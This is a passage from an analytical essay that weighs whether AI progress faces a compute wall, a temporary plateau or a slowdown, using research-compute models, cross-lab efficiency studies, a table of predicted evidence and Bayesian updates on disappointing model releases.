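The case where compute and efficiency both slow follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which ties progress to research compute. Their four-year delay for a one-month horizon is at 50% reliability. At 80%, the delay is seven years. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for a mild decline in returns has a much larger effect, raising the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

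The evidence so far goes against the strict version of this model. The horizon grew faster in 2026, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason at Anthropic. Research compute may have grown faster, as Tadepalli suspects, or AI may be doing some of the work that, in the model, only more experiments can do. The forecast is still useful as a benchmark. If compute growth and progress slow by about the same proportion, the slower compute growth would be enough to explain the slowdown without a wall.

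### Comparing labs, domains and uses of compute

A hard wall for compute should stop every lab that reaches the same scale with similar methods. If one lab stalls while another keeps improving with as much compute, the problem is the first lab's data, methods or luck.

One weak model from a good lab may simply be an inefficient one, because labs get very different results from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. But even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 40 times as much out of their compute as those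 at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and about 75% on a mathematics test. They warn that progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. Both shares may be too high, because their data seem to overstate how much compute grew. Frontier compute rises nearly 5,000-fold in the data, and the best early model, Llama 2 70B, took about 8 × 10^23 operations. Growth of that size from Llama 2 70B would imply a run about eight times as large as the largest known one, by Epoch AI's figure. The data also end before GPT-5, which gained twelve points with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

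Similar scores across several labs aren't enough to show a shared wall either. When Ho and colleagues built the method behind the Epoch index, the top ten models, which came from several companies, were within about four months of progress of each other. Labs hire each other's staff, read the same papers and buy similar chips, so their scores tend to stay close even when all of them are improving fast. If there were a shared wall, labs would get stuck at about the same level even as they kept adding compute and used different data and designs.

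The skills that stall give a clue to the cause. A shortage of human text should slow progress in history and law before programming. Problems with reinforcement learning should slow progress in programming and mathematics first. A shortage of chips should slow almost everything at once.

Other uses of compute provide another check, because a wall in pretraining need not affect them. Microsoft AI reports that its model's scores kept rising through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the curves extended reasonably well to a model with 72 billion. This is weaker evidence than Marin's forecasts because the researchers first had to adjust two constants using the larger model's results.

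### Spending, model sizes and what staff say

Most people have to rely on indirect signs, such as spending. A lab that found a hard wall in pretraining would presumably stop paying for larger runs. But total spending would show this late, if at all, because companies order chips far ahead and also need them to serve customers. A lab might also skip a larger run because reinforcement learning temporarily improves models more for the same money, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

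Model size is just as easy to misread. Microsoft's model has about a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 35 billion of them for each token, half as many as Llama 3.1 70B uses. To make the model cheap to run, Microsoft trained it on over 800 tokens per active parameter, well above the 100 to 200 that it considers close to optimal for this design.

Lab staff know more than outsiders, but most have a reason to favor one answer. Executives who are raising money for data centers benefit if people believe in scaling, and founders with a rival approach benefit if they don't. Critics have past predictions to defend. Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest. Sutskever's company depends on the idea that AI needs new research, so his correction that scaling would not stall deserves more weight than the same words from Altman.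 Similarly, labs that admitted they could keep up the growth of reinforcement learning for only a year or two had little to gain from saying so.

We can infer very little from a lab not publishing its scaling curves, because it would hide excellent ones from competitors and bad ones from investors.

### What each possibility predicts

The table assumes a hard wall for all training compute, a temporary plateau because inputs stop growing, and a slowdown because compute grows more slowly.

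| Evidence | Hard wall | Temporary plateau | Slowdown | Unchanged trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a general index | Flat | Flat, then rising | Rising more slowly | Rising at the old rate |
| Large controlled run | Loss well above forecast | Loss as forecast | Loss as forecast | Loss as forecast |
| Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute | Near zero | Normal, but hard to measure while inputs are flat | Normal | Normal |
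| Labs at the same scale | All stuck | Stuck only if they share the shortage | All still improving | All still improving |
| A lab that adds much more compute | Gains nothing | Improves again | Returns to the old pace | Moves ahead of the trend |
| Spending on larger training runs | Falls after a delay | Already stalled | Grows more slowly | Grows as before |

A flat index fits both a hard wall and a temporary plateau. Only a large controlled run or a lab that adds much more compute would clearly distinguish the two. A slowdown could also come from lower returns. Controlled runs would then show a loss somewhat above the forecast, and the gain from each tenfold increase in compute would shrink without reaching zero.

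### How much should one disappointing release count?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility, such as a wall or a slower trend, after we see new evidence. We start with a probability for each one, called a prior, and multiply it by the chance of seeing that evidence if the possibility were true. We then divide each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

A release counts as disappointing here if a major lab's new flagship fails to take the record on the Epoch index. This happens often even when progress is fast. GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did not take the record, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did. It is therefore reasonable to put the chance of a disappointing release at 50% if the trend is unchanged. The other numbers in the first two rows are rough judgments, chosen for illustration.

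| | Unchanged trend | Slowdown | Temporary plateau | Hard wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of a disappointing release | 50% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| After one disappointment | 51% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| After three at different labs, if independent | 31% | 22% | 30% | 18% |
| After three at different labs, if partly linked | 41% | 24% | 23% | 13% |
| After one new record instead | 73% | 24% | 2% | 1% |

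After one disappointing flagship release, the probability of a hard wall is 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95) divided by a total of 0.5875, or 8%, which is only three percentage points higher than before. A skeptic who started at 25%, with the rest spread fairly evenly, would move to about 33% and would still disagree with someone who started at 5%, even though both had updated correctly.

Three disappointments in a row at different labs are a serious warning. If the failures are independent, they raise the combined probability of a plateau or a wall from 15% to 47%. But a delayed chip or a saturated benchmark could affect all three labs. The row for linked failures assumes that after one failure, the chance of each further one rises to 70% under an unchanged trend, 75% in a slowdown, 95% in a plateau and 97% at a wall. The combined probability then rises to only 35%.

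Three disappointing releases in a row are stronger evidence if the observer chose those three in advance. If each release has a 50% chance of disappointing, a run of at least three turns up somewhere in eight releases about 42% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

A new record is stronger evidence against a wall than a disappointing release is for one. A record cuts the probability of a hard wall to about an eighth of its earlier value, while a disappointing release multiplies it by only 1.6. This applies to a wall for compute as a whole, not just for pretraining, because a lab could still set records through reinforcement learning after pretraining had stopped helping.

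More disappointments would do little to distinguish a hard wall from a temporary plateau, because they are almost equally likely under both. A controlled training run would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a lab published the loss from a frontier-scale run, and that the loss had a 90% chance of being clearly above a forecast made in advance if there were a hard wall, and a 5% chance otherwise, to allow for training mistakes. A loss clearly above the forecast would raise the probability of a wall from 5% to 49%, and a loss that matched the forecast would lower it from 5% to about half a percent.
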